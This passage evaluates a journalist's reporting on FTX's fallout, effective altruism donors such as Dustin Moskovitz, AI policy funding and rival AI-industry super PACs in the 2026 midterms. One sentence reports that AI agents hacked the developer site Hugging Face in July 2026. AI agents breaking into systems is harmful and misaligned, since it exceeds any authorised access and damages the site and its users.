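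Bankman-Fried also invested in the news start-up Semafor, and his family's foundation made grants to ProPublica and to Future Perfect, a section of Vox, after Schleifer had left that company. Alameda secretly lent millions of dollars to the chief executive of The Block. The 2021 reports of Puck's launch investors and first sponsors don't mention FTX or Bankman-Fried, but either could have bought advertising later.

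## What insiders disclosed about FTX's aftermath, Moskovitz and AI safety money

Schleifer couldn't learn from campaign filings or Bankman-Fried's interviews what was happening inside the organisations that had relied on FTX money, so he needed insiders. He let them speak without giving their names, and in November 2022 he offered to talk to EA Forum readers "with anonymity or off-record". A reporter can publish what an anonymous source says but normally can't publish what he hears off the record, though it may help him work out whom to ask next.

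Some of Schleifer's contacts also wanted information from him. He told Jon Kelly in Puck that many political operatives had called or texted him to ask how much of the money moved by Mind the Gap, Barbara Fried's donor network, came from her son. He said he didn't know.

### How to judge "I'm told"

Insider claims in the newsletter often carry a tag such as "I'm told" or "I hear". Readers can't tell from the tag how many people Schleifer spoke to, or whether any of them saw what they described. Readers can still ask how the source could have known and what they gained by talking, but the best way to test a claim is to compare it with a document that comes out later.

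Schleifer passed that test at least once, when Guarding Against Pandemics' tax return confirmed the revenue figure he had "learned". His source had evidently seen the accounts. But a source who is right about a number may still be wrong, or self-serving, about people's motives and moods. Schleifer also heard that Democratic donors had welcomed Fried's departure from Mind the Gap. No document could confirm that, and the people most likely to say it were those who wanted the network to survive.

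The public record sometimes seemed to contradict Schleifer. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* cited his report that two of Bankman-Fried's giving vehicles, the FTX Foundation and Building a Stronger Future, were 501(c)(3) nonprofits, the usual legal form for American charities. Neither appeared in the tax authorities' database, but Schleifer could still have been right, because a new charity may operate for some time before the authorities list it.

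### The resignations

The first of these leaks was a resignation letter, so readers didn't have to trust an unnamed source. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) credited Schleifer with posting their letter on Twitter. The letter also appeared on the EA Forum in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. Its five signatories included Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and Will MacAskill, Bankman-Fried's former mentor. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

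Later that month Schleifer broke the news that Barbara Fried had stepped down as chair of Mind the Gap. He stated the resignation as fact and used "I'm told" only for the email she sent to the board. He wrote that she defended her son in the email and said she did not want to be a distraction while she helped him figure out his next steps.

Schleifer had better access to Mind the Gap than most reporters. He had revealed its existence in 2020, while at Recode, and it was still answering his questions. Bankman-Fried had once told Schleifer that he "consulted" for the network, but Mind the Gap said he never had an official role. Schleifer reported both statements and guessed that Bankman-Fried had given his mother some informal advice.

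Schleifer reported that Mind the Gap had 2,200 donors and had helped move hundreds of millions of dollars to progressive causes in four years. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Operative Mom Steps Down From Dem Dark Money Group*, drawing on Schleifer's earlier work, reported that the network often asked donors to keep quiet so that Republicans would not notice its interest in a race and spend money to match it. That discretion would have been difficult to maintain with a chair whose surname was widely in the news.

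Other outlets repeated the resignation without adding evidence. The Daily Caller News Foundation relied on Puck, got no reply from Fried and could not reach the network. Fox Business' *Sam Bankman-Fried's professor mother penned 2013 essay shredding 'philosophy of personal responsibility'* stated the resignation as fact but wrongly called Mind the Gap a super PAC. The network advised donors and gave no money itself. Fried's departure is therefore an uncontradicted claim by a well-placed reporter, whose only source for her email is unnamed.

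Schleifer also wrote that Gabe Bankman-Fried had resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics that week because his surname had become a liability. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported instead that Gabe had left an undisclosed role at Mind the Gap. It probably misread Schleifer, who placed Gabe's mother at Mind the Gap and Gabe at Guarding Against Pandemics. The lobbying group's income fell to almost nothing in 2023, but that doesn't establish when he left, so the account of his resignation depends on Schleifer's reporting.

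### Whether Moskovitz would rescue the projects

The Future Fund said it had committed more than $160 million, and many recipients had not received all their money. In the conversation with Kelly, Schleifer asked whether Moskovitz would save Bankman-Fried's "orphaned projects" and said he had reported that the two sides were in talks.

Two public statements made this plausible. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, had received a third of its $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future. ProPublica said the foundation was talking to other funders about taking over some of the foundation's grants, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). Moskovitz wrote on Twitter that he would "try" to "repair the damage Sam did". Inside Philanthropy asked whether he meant paying the stranded grantees or only restoring the movement's reputation.

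Open Philanthropy announced that it would consider FTX grantees who worked in its focus areas, but would judge them alongside everyone else. It also said it would have to raise its standards because more organisations would be competing for its money. Schleifer's report of talks may therefore have been accurate even if many of the projects got nothing from them. He reported only talks, and neither ProPublica's statement nor Moskovitz's confirms a deal.

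### An "existential crisis" and the money that followed

Schleifer told Kelly that Bankman-Fried's fall had "created an existential crisis for effective altruism" because a great deal of money had vanished and Bankman-Fried had become the movement's brand.

The loss of money was serious at first. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community, and hoped the pause would last about a month. Its own available capital had also fallen that year, partly because Meta's shares had dropped. But it had no money invested in FTX, promised to honour its existing commitments, and still expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades. The movement had to cut back its plans, but with a funder of that size it was unlikely to disappear.

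By 2026 far more money was available. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was on track to give away $2 billion that year, after giving $7 billion in its whole history (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of that goes to global health and animal welfare, but the AI grants are large too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received $36 million in November 2025. When AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach.

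The co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match them, Fortune (2026) reported. Smith cited an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Only part of this would go to EA causes, and much of it depends on the share prices of two young companies and on whether donors keep their pledges.

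His prediction about the brand has held up better. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the EA label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many hits to its reputation. Berger still defends the goal of using reason and evidence to help others, and Coefficient still funds EA organisations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's leaders Dario and Daniela Amodei have also distanced themselves from the movement, although Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Donors now support many of the same causes without using the EA label.

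### "DustinBucks"

"DustinBucks", published on 20 March 2024, is Schleifer's most detailed account of Moskovitz, the movement's remaining mega-donor. It opens with a previously unreported meeting on a Thursday in February at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, where President Biden met Moskovitz, then 39, for the first time. Schleifer thought Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to put Biden in the White House. The meeting was ostensibly about AI safety, which Schleifer wrote had consumed Moskovitz for a year or two, but Schleifer thought it was obvious that Biden's side hoped Moskovitz and Tuna would pay for another campaign.

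Moskovitz had never been comfortable in that role. In September 2016 he committed $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton and published an essay, "Compelled to Act", in which he admitted he had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. He later regretted not getting involved sooner. Schleifer found him unusually well read about politics and almost hostile to influence-peddling, and thought his scruples had sometimes kept him from using his money to get what he wanted.

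Some of the article's claims are much better supported than others. Moskovitz confirmed the meeting on the record, saying that he and Tuna "were excited to meet President Biden and thank him for his work". He didn't mention AI or money in that quotation, so the reader depends on Schleifer and his sources for what the meeting was about.

A source told Schleifer that the couple gave the Biden campaign at least one "super-max" contribution of $929,000 shortly after the meeting. A candidate's own committee can't accept that much from one person, so the money goes to a joint fundraising committee, which divides it among the campaign, the national party and state parties. That committee must name the donor in its public reports, and Schleifer published before the report for that quarter was due. If the source had invented the contribution, Schleifer would have risked an embarrassing correction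 within weeks, which is a reason to take the claim seriously.

The estimate for 2020 carries no such risk. Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to elect Biden, and Schleifer was told that the real total, including dark money, was "probably more like twice that". Public filings can't confirm the total. Someone who worked for Moskovitz or for the groups he funded could have known it, but might also have wanted to make him look more powerful. The summary above Schleifer's article said instead that Moskovitz had spent "up to $100 million". Twice a sum above $50 million is more than $100 million, so the summary turned a rough estimate into a maximum. Schleifer had used the same round figure for Bankman-Fried in 2022.

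He also heard that the cheque was "just the start". Earlier that month he had told Tech'ed Up that Moskovitz had spent "a gajillion dollars" in 2016, had done the same in 2020 and would do it a third time. These forecasts were hard to get wrong, because any second gift would have fulfilled the first and neither named a sum to compare with the 2024 filings, which in any case cover only disclosed money. His forecast about Elon Musk in the same interview was easier to test. He said he was very sceptical that Musk would ever give formally to political campaigns, but Musk became the largest known donor of the 2024 election.

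### AI safety as a donor's interest

AI safety appears in these stories mainly as something that political donors care about. Schleifer told Kelly that it was among the causes receiving millions, along with direct cash transfers and Democratic politics, and that the politics interested him most. In his first Forum post, as Teddy, he had also named the "collision between EA and Democratic politics" as a particular interest. On the podcast he mentioned nuclear war and "AI apocalypse, blah, blah, blah", then went back to who was funding whom. He explained why Moskovitz gave to politicians but said much less about what the money for AI policy was buying.

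Two other outlets had looked into that five months before "DustinBucks". Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023 for AI and biosecurity research, and $97 million since 2019 to a technology think tank at Georgetown University.

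Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some also feared that licensing rules would protect the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows and that financial gain did not motivate its funders. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. The senators' offices that answered said their fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy.

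A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published in Semafor, described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Some of the new money came from donors other than Moskovitz. Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

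Politico and Semafor could follow grants, job listings and lobbying registrations. Schleifer's contacts told him about a private hotel meeting that would not have appeared in those records. The two outlets' reporting could still have improved his interpretation of the meeting. Biden may have wanted a donation, but Moskovitz had been funding AI policy work for years, so AI was probably more than a polite excuse for him to attend.

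Politico also raised the question of Moskovitz's own investments. He joined a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, and told Politico he had invested for the same reasons he gave to charity and would put any returns into philanthropy. Schleifer had noticed this way of thinking by 2021, when he told Hartmann that people in Silicon Valley often treated investing in start-ups as a way of giving back. He then asked, "is that always really giving back? I don't know."

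### AI companies' political money at the Times

At the New York Times, Schleifer began covering the AI companies' own political spending. In February 2026, Schleifer reported in *Anthropic donates $20M to Public First* that Anthropic and OpenAI now had well-funded political groups that would oppose each other in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, the group aligned with OpenAI, had raised more than $125 million, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), which cited the Times.

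Anthropic's $20 million gift went to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Semafor and the headline on Schleifer's story, as an aggregator listed it, said the money went to a super PAC. The gift is public knowledge because Anthropic chose to announce it.

Schleifer returned to the rivalry in a late May story, excerpted in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms* (Goddard, 2026). The two networks had spent nearly $24 million and promised over $100 million more. According to a summary of Schleifer's *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War*, which has the kind of inside detail he used to gather at Puck, the groups refused to cooperate even when they backed the same candidate, and one pressed members of Congress to keep their distance from the other. The feud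 led to cancelled advertising and left candidates afraid of getting caught between the two groups.

Schleifer called the contest "effectively a proxy war" between the companies. OpenAI objected that it had not donated to any super PAC. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, a blogger's commentary on the story, accepted that this was technically true. But it noted that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman funds Leading the Future and that the company's head of global affairs encouraged its creation. OpenAI says both acted in a personal capacity. As with the FTX executive Ryan Salame's gifts, the donor's name in a filing doesn't show whose interests Brockman's money serves, though there is no suggestion that the money is anyone else's.

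On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, Axios reported. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were paying to oppose the group their company's president funds.

According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores. They then cut back sharply as voters turned against data centres and the threat to jobs. The Campaign Legal Center calculated in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to the industry's political groups by late September. There was therefore probably enough money for the further $100 million that Schleifer reported in May, but five days before the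 election the largest network was spending only modestly, and mostly in safe seats.
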